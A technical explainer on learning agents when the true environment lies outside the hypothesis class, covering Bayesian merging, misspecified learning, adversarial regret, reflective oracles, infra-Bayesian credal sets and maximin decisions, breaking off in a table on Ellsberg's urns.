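# Non-realizable environments and sets of candidate environments in the theory of learning agents

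## What realizability is and why an agent cannot count on it

A learning agent is a system that acts in an environment it only partly knows and adjusts its behaviour as it makes observations. Theorems about such agents guarantee that, after enough experience, the agent's predictions will be accurate or its reward will come close to the best available. Most of these guarantees assume realizability, which means that the true environment was on the agent's initial list of possible environments. The assumption fails whenever the world is more complicated than anything the agent can compute. A faster processor does not solve this, because the processor is itself part of the world. In infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory and the main proposal for doing without realizability, a single hypothesis can be a whole set of environments, and the agent judges a plan by how it performs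 in the worst of them.

### Agents, environments and regret

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each round. A lamp then either lights, which is worth one point, or stays dark. The left button lights the lamp half the time. The agent considers two hypotheses about the right button: it lights the lamp nine times in ten (the generous machine) or two times in ten (the stingy machine).

Each machine is an environment, a rule that takes the history of actions and observations and the current action, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. These two machines ignore the history, but an environment may use all of it. The agent's policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing an action given the history. The two machines form the hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses the agent starts with. The prior is the probability the agent gives each machine before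 the first press, say 0.3 for the generous machine and 0.7 for the stingy one. After each observation, Bayes' rule shifts these weights towards whichever machine made the observation more probable.

Regret is a stated benchmark's reward minus the agent's reward. The usual benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows the true environment. If the machine is generous, that policy presses the right button and earns 0.9 points a round on average. An agent that presses left for 100 rounds earns about 50 points while the benchmark earns about 90, so the agent's regret is about 40. Theorists look for policies whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because their average regret per round then approaches zero.

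### What a Bayesian learner gets in the realizable case

A learning problem is realizable when the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class. The agent has a grain of truth when its prior gives the true environment a positive probability. The two conditions are equivalent for a finite or countable class in which every member has positive prior probability. When the hypotheses form a continuous range, the true environment can belong to the class and still have prior probability zero.

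A grain of truth in the prior can strongly limit a learner's mistakes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, works through an easy case in which the truth is a fixed sequence of symbols with prior weight w, and the learner always guesses the symbol that is most probable under its averaged beliefs. Whenever it guesses wrong, it had given the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it has assigned to the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can never drop below w, because the true hypothesis alone contributes w to it. The learner therefore makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, which means no more than nine if w is one in a thousand.

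The central result for stochastic environments is the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P be the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations and Q the learner's distribution. The theorem requires P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. A grain of truth is enough, since Q then gives every event at least w times its true probability. Under this condition, Q's forecasts merge with P's with P-probability one, in the sense that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, given the observations so far, goes to zero. These events include ones that depend on the entire infinite future, such as a certain symbol never appearing again. The theorem does not require the process to be stationary or its rounds to be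 independent.

The theorem guarantees what a forecaster needs, but not all that an agent needs. The environment and the agent's policy together produce the distribution P, so the agent's predictions become accurate only for the policy it follows. Such accuracy can be of little use, as the button example shows. Under the prior above, the right button has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 points and the left button has 0.5, so an agent that looks one round ahead presses left. Pressing left reveals nothing about the right button, so the agent keeps pressing left forever. Its predictions are faultless from the first round, but if the machine is generous, the agent loses 0.4 points every round by not pressing right.

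Exploration closes this gap. Thompson sampling explores by drawing a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acting on it for a while. Leike proved that the value of this policy converges to that of the optimal policy, but the proof also assumes that the true environment is in the class.

### Laplace's rule on three sequences

A coin gives a simple example of what happens otherwise. A forecaster assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips.

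In the first case, the coin is real and lands heads 65% of the time. By the law of large numbers, h/n tends to 0.65, and so does the forecast. The problem is realizable, because a bias of 0.65 is among the hypotheses, but the forecaster has no grain of truth, because a uniform prior over a continuous range gives any exact value probability zero. *Merging of Opinions*, a QuantEcon lecture with simulations, concludes that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to such a coin. The frequency of heads is certain to tend to exactly 0.65, but the forecaster gives that event probability zero. Convergence here needs a separate proof, and it is slower for some questions than for others. QuantEcon simulated two forecasters of this coin with opposed priors. Their forecasts for the next flip started at 0.11 and 0.89 and were about 0.01 apart after 600 flips. The distance between their beliefs about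 the whole future, on a scale from 0 to 1, was still 0.23.

Now suppose the flips alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. No bias describes this sequence, so the problem is non-realizable. The forecast still settles at 1/2, which is the true frequency of heads and the best description in the class, but it is useless for predicting the next flip. The forecast is exactly 1/2 after an even number of flips and slightly above 1/2 after an odd number, even though the next flip is then always tails.

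In the last sequence the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on.

| Run just finished | Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.400 | heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.667 | tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.353 | heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.667 | tails |
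| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.338 | heads |

At the end of every run of heads the forecast is exactly 2/3, and at the ends of successive runs of tails it falls towards 1/3. Each time it favours the side that is about to stop coming up. The forecast then needs roughly the first third of the new run to get back to 1/2, so the stretches of error grow along with the runs, and the forecast never settles, however much data the forecaster has. In a run of 2²⁰ flips (a little over a million), the forecaster guesses wrong about 350,000 times in a row.

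The forecaster guesses wrong about a third of the time on the doubling sequence, which is less often than on strict alternation. But its beliefs don't converge on the doubling sequence, because the frequency has no limit and the class contains nothing for them to converge to. On the alternating sequence, they at least converge to a true statement about frequencies.

### Why the true environment falls outside the class

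The forecaster would have made at most nine mistakes if it had started with a richer class that gave the doubling rule a weight of one in a thousand. Adding a hypothesis this way works for any particular sequence that somebody thinks of in advance. It does not work in general, because a hypothesis that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the agent observes, and an agent with limited resources must leave most hypotheses at zero.

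An agent cannot count on realizability because its computing power is limited. To apply Bayes' rule, it has to work out what each hypothesis predicts, so every hypothesis in the class must take less computation to run than the agent itself. Appel, writing as Diffractor in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, concludes that the setting is non-realizable whenever the environment is computationally more complex than the learning algorithm. This is always the case for an agent in the physical world. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They hold this false belief with probability one because every hypothesis they consider takes little computation to run.

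The opposite approach is to include every computable environment in the hypothesis class, as Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI does. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, so no environment in its class could contain it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that this approach defines rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about.

They also raise an objection to the complexity argument. A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, since both could have a short description. In one sense the agent would then contain the right hypothesis. But it could not calculate what that hypothesis predicts for tomorrow, and without the prediction it cannot use Bayes' rule to tell whether tomorrow's observation counts for or against the hypothesis. So the objection does not establish realizability in any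 form that the theorems could use.

The agent's own presence in the world makes realizability even harder to achieve, because a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, including the part that stores the model. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent cannot fit inside its own head. This becomes a practical problem as soon as the agent considers changing its own code or has to predict what it will do next year.

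Other agents pose a further problem, even when the agent is cleanly separated from its environment, because they can make the assumption of realizability contradictory rather than merely optimistic. If a rival of similar ability is modelling the agent, then an exact model of the rival contains the rival's model of the agent, which contains the agent's model of the rival. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the contents of a box depend on a forecast of the agent's choice.

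### The diagonal argument

Take the two buttons again and add a predictor. Before each round the predictor writes down "left" or "right" as its forecast of the agent's press, and the agent earns a point if it presses the other button. Suppose that the agent's policy is a deterministic program, that the predictor is always right, and that the agent possesses an exact model of the predictor and has time to run it before pressing. Then:

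1. The agent runs the model and obtains the forecast. Say that it is "left".
2. Pressing left would earn nothing and pressing right would earn a point, so the agent presses right.
3. Had the forecast been "right", the same reasoning would have led the agent to press left.
4. Either way the agent's press differs from the forecast, so the predictor is wrong, which contradicts the supposition that it is always right.

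The suppositions cannot all be true. If the predictor is accurate, the agent cannot have a model of it that is both exact and fast enough to use, so the true environment is missing from the hypothesis class. When the predictor works by simulation, the plan fails because of running time. If the agent's program takes T steps to choose a button, a predictor that runs this program takes at least T steps. An agent that runs the predictor before choosing would then need more than T steps, which contradicts the assumption that it takes T.

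The same construction works against forecasters. Leike, following Shane Legg, defines for any forecaster a sequence that it cannot learn, in which each symbol is one that the forecaster has just given a probability of at most one half. After t rounds the forecaster has assigned the sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. With a grain of truth of weight w, that probability could never fall below w, so the sequence cannot have had any positive weight. For Laplace's rule, with ties going to heads, the construction yields the strict alternation from before (heads, tails, heads, tails). An environment therefore needs only enough computing power to run a given learner and compare two numbers in order to be one that the learner cannot learn.

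Kosoy told AXRP that an environment containing agents who predict us is "necessarily" outside the hypotheses we consider, which is somewhat stronger than the argument allows. A one-line program can predict an agent that always presses left, and the agent can include that program among its hypotheses. The contradiction requires an agent that responds to the forecast and has a reason to make it wrong. An agent that maximises reward will sometimes have such a reason, so the problem can still arise.

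A correct forecast becomes possible if the agent can randomise. Suppose the predictor announces a probability of "left" instead of a single word, and the agent earns its point by pressing the button with the lower probability, or either button if they are equal. A deterministic agent still makes every forecast wrong. If the agent tosses a fair coin, the correct forecast is one half, both buttons are then equally good, and the agent has no reason to do anything else. Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of solution, a Nash equilibrium in which each move has probability 1/3.

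When agents learn about one another, the problem of achieving realizability is called the grain-of-truth problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs agents that have a grain of truth and predict their own actions along with everything else. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines with access to the same device, and answers at random when a definite answer would create a paradox.

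Demski and Garrabrant note that agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, so randomising removes the contradiction but does not solve the complexity problem. Randomising also works only if the predictor cannot read the coin. Diffractor does not assume that the agent has such a coin, arguing that an agent inside the world has no guaranteed source of private randomness. A very small robot, for example, might have room only for a fast, insecure pseudorandom generator, whose output a predictor could compute. The four steps above would still apply with that predictor.

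### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The rest of the subject depends on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where a person can measure the chances, as with a die, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are yellow or black in unknown numbers. Drawing a red ball is a matter of risk, since its chance is 1/3. The chance of drawing yellow is uncertain in Knight's sense because it could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and we can't tell the exact value from the description of the urn.

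A Bayesian picks a single probability distribution anyway, and so turns all uncertainty into risk. The coin forecaster did this twice. It spread its belief evenly over the biases, which is a precise probability distribution and not an absence of opinion, and it gave probability one to the flips being independent. The second choice caused its failure on the doubling sequence, because the forecaster could not express the belief that some law governs the flips while having no idea which law.

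Knight's notion is informal and has several competing mathematical versions. Infra-Bayesianism represents it with sets of probability distributions. Kosoy's standard example is an infinite string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the remaining bits may be anything, including the output of a process that no computer could reproduce. No single probability distribution expresses this, because any distribution also assigns probabilities to the remaining bits. The set of all distributions that make every second bit zero expresses it exactly. An agent can learn that the true environment lies in that set, and make use of the zeros, without having the true environment as a hypothesis.

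### Where set-valued hypotheses came from

Imprecise probability, a branch of decision theory with uses in mathematical economics, already worked with sets of probability distributions. Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told AXRP that she had barely read that literature when she had the idea, and that the main novelty was connecting it with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. She had earlier written a series of posts on what she called incomplete models. Appel tried to condense them into one short text and found that the mathematics did not quite work. Kosoy then found a more general structure that included the earlier ideas as special cases. They published the first technical posts on 27 August 2020, after five months of joint work. By Appel's account, nearly all the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, while he fleshed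 out the proofs and did the writing. The pair went on to develop infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an agent can reason about a universe that it is part of, which Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Work on bandit problems followed in 2024. The founding post now opens with a warning that its notation is obsolete, and refers newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

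## What single-model learning still guarantees when the truth is outside the class

Infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that a hypothesis is a single environment. Learning theorists already had several ways to handle non-realizability that keep this assumption, and the heavier machinery is unnecessary where one of them is enough. An agent can keep using Bayes' rule and settle for the closest hypothesis it has. It can accept a regret bound that grows with the error of its model, or drop hypotheses and compete with a list of fixed actions. It can also enlarge its hypothesis class until the class contains agents like itself.

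### The closest wrong model

Robert Berk showed in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution P. Under mild conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses Q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from P:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and it is large when Q gives a low probability to something that happens often. It is also the average evidence that a single observation provides against Q relative to the truth, P. The odds between two hypotheses therefore shift exponentially fast towards the one with the smaller divergence, and the prior soon stops mattering.

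If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose an agent observes a fair coin but considers only the biases 1/4 and 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4 and each tail divides them by three, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. The agent will become almost certain of each bias in turn, infinitely often.

Berk's measure of closeness does not take reward into account. In a variant of the two-button example, the machine behind the right button also flashes a colour, red or blue, that carries no reward. Its lamp lights 40% of the time, and its colour is red 90% of the time, independently of the lamp. The left button still lights its lamp half the time. The agent has two hypotheses about the right-hand machine. The first has the correct colour probabilities but gives the lamp a 60% chance of lighting. The second has the correct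 lamp probability but treats the two colours as equally likely. The agent sees what the right-hand machine does in every round, whichever button it presses, so exploration plays no role in the example.

The divergences are about 0.08 for the hypothesis that is wrong about the lamp and 0.37 for the one that is wrong about the colours. After 100 rounds, the odds typically favour the first by around three trillion to one. The agent presses right, expecting 0.6 points a round but getting 0.4, when pressing left would have earned 0.5. The low rewards count against the first hypothesis, but the colours count more heavily against the second. The second would have led the agent to the correct button, but it ends up with almost no weight because it is wrong about the colours, which are irrelevant to that choice.

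When the agent's actions determine its data, which model is closest depends on what the agent does. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) builds this dependence into a solution concept. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given her beliefs, and she believes only in the models that fit best under the strategies being played. For a single agent that moves between states, *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) weights the divergence at each state and action by how often the agent's own behaviour produces that pair. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the loop in which behaviour determines the data, the data determine the best-fitting model, and the model determines behaviour. Under moderate conditions, a misspecified Bayesian learner converges to an equilibrium.

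Some of these fixed points are bad. Suppose the agent has two models of the buttons, and neither is true:

| Chance that the lamp lights | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Left-leaning model | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Right-leaning model | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An agent that presses left sees the lamp light half the time. That is much nearer to the left-leaning model's prediction of 0.6 than to the right-leaning model's 0.2, so the agent comes to believe the left-leaning model, under which pressing left is best. An agent that presses right sees the lamp light 80% of the time, which fits the right-leaning model better, so it keeps pressing right. Both are Berk–Nash equilibria, but the agent that presses left averages 0.3 fewer points a round.

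The earlier agent got stuck on the left button because it lacked data about the right one, and exploration fixed that. Exploration helps little here, because a left press adds about as much evidence for the left-leaning model as a right press takes away. The agent therefore keeps believing that model unless it spends about half its rounds on the right button. It would do far better to ignore both models and keep track of the rewards from each button.

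### Paying for the error

A different approach keeps the theorems of the realizable case and adds a penalty. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, list it among the existing ways to relax realizability. Schematically, the bound looks like this:

regret after T rounds ≤ (the bound for the realizable case) + C · ε · T

When the true environment is outside the class, the average regret no longer goes to zero but levels off at about Cε, where ε is the distance between the true environment and the nearest member of the class, and C is a constant that depends on the setting. With C = 1 and ε = 0.001, this adds about ten points of regret over 10,000 rounds, which would be acceptable to most engineers.

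Here ε is the model's largest error in any state. Appel and Kosoy object that these bounds typically need a model that approximates the environment well in every state, whereas realistic approximations are accurate only in particular regions. Suppose a household robot has an excellent model of every room except the cellar, where its predictions are off by 0.5. Then ε is 0.5, and the penalty over 10,000 rounds is 5,000 points. The cellar's error can't simply be weighted by the time the robot spends there, because the robot's plans determine that time, and if its model overestimates the rewards in the cellar, it will go there. Appel and Kosoy add that most such work covers only model-free learning, in which the agent estimates how valuable its actions are without modelling how the environment changes.

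The coin forecaster shows how quickly the bound becomes uninformative. When heads and tails alternate, the true chance of heads on the next flip is always 0 or 1, so any fixed bias is wrong by at least 1/2 on every other flip. A penalty of half a point per guess is no better than random guessing would do.

### Competing with the best action in hindsight

An agnostic guarantee makes no assumption that the environment belongs to a class. It compares the learner with a given class of strategies instead. In the simplest case the strategies are K fixed actions. If action a would have earned rₜ(a) in round t, and the learner chose aₜ, its regret is

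R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − E[ Σₜ rₜ(aₜ) ]

The first term is the total for the best single action, chosen in hindsight. Keeping this regret low sounds hopeless if an adversary may pick the rewards, but the Exp3 algorithm, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 2002, manages it:

1. Exp3 keeps a weight for each action and draws an action with probability roughly proportional to its weight, plus a little uniform exploration.
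2. It divides the reward it receives by the probability of the action it drew. An action with probability 0.1 gets ten times the credit, one time in ten, so on average every action receives credit equal to its true reward, including the actions that the learner rarely tries.
3. It multiplies the weight of the drawn action by an exponential of this credit.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Exp3's regret is at most of order √(T K ln K), even if an adversary who knows the algorithm has fixed every reward beforehand. With two buttons and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 118 points, or roughly one point per hundred rounds. The table above poses no problem for Exp3, because the algorithm does not use a model.

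The value of the guarantee depends on the comparison class. On the alternating coin, each fixed guess is right half the time, so a learner can have zero regret against the fixed guesses and still be wrong on every second flip. A stronger benchmark would include the policy "guess the opposite of the last flip" and every other policy that might matter, but the number of policies can then be enormous. In an episode of ten presses, with a lamp that is lit or dark after each, a deterministic policy specifies one of two presses for each of 1,023 possible lamp records, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies.

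Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call the situation hopeless for a class that is finite but large, because the regret grows as the square root of the class's size. Regret grows this fast when trying one policy gives no information about the others. If the policies only choose among a few actions in response to a context that the agent cannot influence, a relative of Exp3 called Exp4 has regret that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. For infinite classes, a guarantee may be impossible. If one action among infinitely many gives a reward of one and the rest give zero, no learner can reliably find it.

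Sequential environments pose a harder problem. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In a robust version, nature may pick these probabilities from a set at every step. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem of Tian and co-authors, who constructed a family of such robust processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight grows at least exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.

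A lock illustrates how an exponential lower bound can arise. Suppose the lock has two buttons, opens only after the correct sequence of 30 presses, and gives no sign of progress before then. There are 2³⁰ possible sequences, more than a billion, so a learner needs hundreds of millions of episodes, on average, to open the lock once, while the best policy in hindsight opens it in every episode. Appel and Kosoy avoid the lower bound by changing the benchmark to maximin regret, which compares the agent only with the reward it could have guaranteed in the worst case.

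Adversarial methods do not entirely remove the need for realizability either. Appel and Kosoy point out that where these methods are tractable, the environment must still have a simple, unambiguous description within each trial. In an adversarial linear bandit, for instance, the adversary can change the reward function between rounds, but in each round the reward must be a linear function of the action.

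### Environments that react

The hindsight benchmark is also odd because it treats the rewards on offer in each round as fixed when calculating what another action would have collected. If the environment reacts to the agent, another action would have led to different rewards being offered.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 104. Cooperating in every round against the same recorded moves, 99 of which were defections, would have earned 3 points. Defection is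 therefore the best action in hindsight, and the agent has zero regret, even though it would have earned 300 points if it had actually cooperated throughout.

Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a different measure in 2012, policy regret, which reruns the environment as it would have reacted to the alternative. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t after the agent has played a₁ to aₜ. Then

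policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − E[ Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

The defector's policy regret is 196 points. Policy regret is the more sensible measure when the environment contains other agents, but it is much harder to guarantee. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no learner can keep its policy regret sublinear against every environment with unlimited memory. For example, two machines might each have a different correct button and give a point in every round if the agent's first press was correct, and nothing otherwise. A learner that does not know which button is correct will choose wrongly with probability at least one half on one of the machines, and it can't make up the loss. If the environment remembers only a bounded number of recent actions, a learner can repeat each choice in long blocks, so that the reaction to earlier choices wears off, and reach a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

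### A class that contains its own learners

If other agents make the environment too complicated, one could try to include those agents in the hypothesis class. Kosoy and Pathak describe the obstacle with two players, Alice and Bob, who know the game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, and if Bob adopts it, Alice faces an opponent she has ruled out. A solution to the grain-of-truth problem would be a large class for which this does not happen.

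*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small class of strategies that contains an optimal reply to any prior over its members. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each strategy cooperates until a set round (possibly never reached) or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and by a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993, such Bayesian players end up close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. If tit-for-tat is added to the class, however, the optimal reply is no longer in it.

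Adding that reply as well doesn't help in general. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the addition changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its optimal policy, which may be missing from the first player's class. The players need a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the optimal agents defined over it.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the tool for this, the reflective oracle, in 2015. The oracle can be asked whether a given randomised program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It answers yes if the probability is greater than p, no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if the two are equal. The program may itself consult the oracle and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts, as the agent with the two buttons did to its predictor. A fair coin toss again removes the contradiction, but this time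 the oracle makes the toss. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random. If a program might run forever, the oracle also decides how to divide the probability that it never halts between the outputs 0 and 1.

Leike and colleagues used the class of all environments that randomised programs with access to one such oracle can generate. This class includes every computable environment and, because the oracle can also answer questions about mixtures, a Bayesian mixture over the whole class. An agent with two actions can choose optimally by asking the oracle whether the first has a higher value than the second. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but either action is then optimal. So the class contains its own Bayes-optimal agents, and each of them has a grain of truth even when its environment contains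 other such agents.

A grain of truth does not guarantee that an agent acts well. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues construct a pair of priors under which the first player endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails while the second always plays heads. Either player could win every round by changing its play, but neither does, because each prior gives a high probability to an environment in which any deviation brings zero reward forever. Thompson sampling explores enough to overcome such priors. If all players use it in a computable multi-agent environment, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to one, even if the players do not know the game beforehand.

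Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues concede in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper also worked on the new one, which supplies a proof for Bayesian players in known repeated games and explains why older impossibility theorems don't apply. John Nachbar's theorem, for example, assumes that for every randomised strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that takes only actions that the randomised strategy plays with more than some fixed probability. The reflective class contains randomised strategies with no such counterpart.

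The drawback of reflective oracles is that no program can compute them. Leike and colleagues proved, however, that some are limit-computable, using a search that builds partial tables of answers at increasing precision and backtracks whenever a table is found to be inconsistent. The search produces a sequence of guesses for each answer that converges to a correct one, but no one can tell at any point how far it still has to go. Wyeth and colleagues raise the further difficulty that all players have to use the same oracle. They find it hard to see how to justify this for people in general, and suggest that it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

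Kosoy and Pathak still list the grain-of-truth problem as open in 2026, despite what they call "some recent progress using reflective oracles". The existing solution covers idealised players with a common oracle, but not agents with a limited running time, which are the agents for which realizability was in doubt. Meulemans and colleagues build on the same line of work and replace the oracle with the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Their agents also predict their own actions, which lets them treat those actions as evidence about what similar agents will do.

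Reflective oracles also bear directly on Kosoy's example of a string in which every second bit is zero and the rest may be anything. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asks whether a predictor that mixes over single, complete hypotheses can learn a regularity of this kind, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it", when no computable process generates the odd bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which mixes over all programs and favours short ones, can fail to learn such regularities.

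The mixture succeeds when the programs in its class can consult a reflective oracle. The class then contains a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the mixture's own forecasts on the odd ones, because programs can consult the oracle about the mixture. This hypothesis has a prior weight of at least 2⁻ᵏ, where k depends on the length of its description. It agrees with the mixture on the odd bits, so the two can differ only on the even bits. The earlier bound on the mistakes of a learner with a grain of truth therefore applies to the even bits alone, and the mixture can guess wrong on at most k of them, whatever process produces the odd ones. Kusum extends the result to rules that only put upper and lower bounds on the probability of the next bit. Under every process that satisfies the bounds, the forecasts almost surely approach the permitted range.

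So a single-model predictor with an uncomputable oracle can learn what a set of environments represents, but this result covers only prediction. The mixture still assigns a precise probability to every odd bit, though it may have learned no pattern in those bits, and an agent that maximised expected reward under the mixture would act on those probabilities.

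## Credal sets and the worst-case decision rule

An agent that has learned nothing about the odd bits can avoid inventing probabilities for them by keeping a set of distributions and choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance across the set. Most of the arguments for and against this rule come from statistics, economics and philosophy.

### The set and the rule

Consider a single choice. The agent picks an action a without knowing the state b of the world, and receives a reward r(a, b). Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, represents the agent's uncertainty with a credal set, a closed convex set C of probability distributions over the states. Convex means that C contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of them. A quantity f that depends on the state then has a lower and an upper expectation:

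L(f) = min { E_P[f] : P ∈ C }

U(f) = max { E_P[f] : P ∈ C }

Each determines the other, since U(f) = −L(−f). The maximin rule picks the action whose reward has the highest lower expectation:

a* = argmaxₐ min { E_P[r(a, b)] : P ∈ C }

When C contains only one distribution, the worst-case rule is ordinary expected-reward maximisation. Suppose the left button lights its lamp half the time, and the agent knows only that the right button's chance is between 0.4 and 0.7. The lower expectations are 0.5 and 0.4, so a maximin agent presses left. A Bayesian who estimated the right button's chance at the midpoint, 0.55, would press right.

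The rule is attractive for a theory of learning because it guarantees the agent an expected reward of at least the maximin value whenever the true distribution is in C, even if the agent does not know which member of C is the true one.

Adding mixtures and limits of the distributions in a credal set to that set doesn't change a maximin decision. Under a mixture of P and Q, an action's expected reward lies between its expected rewards under P and under Q, so the mixture can't be worse than both. If an action's expected reward is at least some bound under every distribution in a sequence, it is also at least that bound under the limit. An agent that takes the lamp's chance to be either 0.4 or 0.7 therefore acts like one that also allows every value in between.

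Adding mixtures to a set can still change which beliefs it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which one expert assigns X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another assigns them 2/3 each, and both consider X and Y independent. If we average the two opinions, X and Y each have probability 1/2, but the probability that both happen is 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. A convex set containing both opinions must also contain this average, so it no longer represents the experts' agreement that X and Y are independent. Adding the mixtures doesn't change any lower expectation, however, and a maximin agent's decision depends only on lower expectations.

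### Why tossing a coin can help

Kosoy also allows the agent to randomise, and notes that a randomised choice can be strictly better than every deterministic one. Suppose the agent earns a point for guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls, and the chance of red lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Guessing red and guessing black each have a lower expectation of 0.3. If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, it is right half the time whatever the urn contains, so the lower expectation rises to 0.5.

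A Bayesian never gains by randomising, because the value of a randomised choice is an average of the values of the actions it might select, and an average can't exceed the best of them. The maximin agent can gain because its two guesses have different worst cases, a shortage of red balls for one and a surplus for the other, so no single urn is bad for both. This benefit requires the distribution to be fixed before the coin lands. If the person filling the urn could see the toss first, the value would fall back to 0.3.

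The rule has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game against nature, although, as Kosoy stresses, the opponent only represents the agent's aversion to the Knightian part of its uncertainty. The minimax theorem implies that, when there are finitely many actions and states and the agent may randomise, C contains a least favourable distribution under which the agent's choice is also optimal in the ordinary Bayesian sense. In the guessing game, that distribution makes red and black equally likely. A maximin agent facing one decision therefore behaves like a Bayesian whose prior depends on the available options. Convexity matters because a set containing only 0.3 and 0.7 would not include the even prior.

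### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment is the best-known evidence that people do not always use a single prior. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. There are four bets, one for each combination of urn and colour, and each pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. People typically value red and black bets on the same urn equally, but they value bets on urn I more than bets on urn II.

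| Winning draw | Value with a single prior q for red in urn II | Value with the interval from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t | Value when t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, urn I | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Black, urn I | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Red, urn II | $100q | $100(1/2 − t) | $30 |
| Black, urn II | $100(1 − q) | $100(1/2 − t) | $30 |

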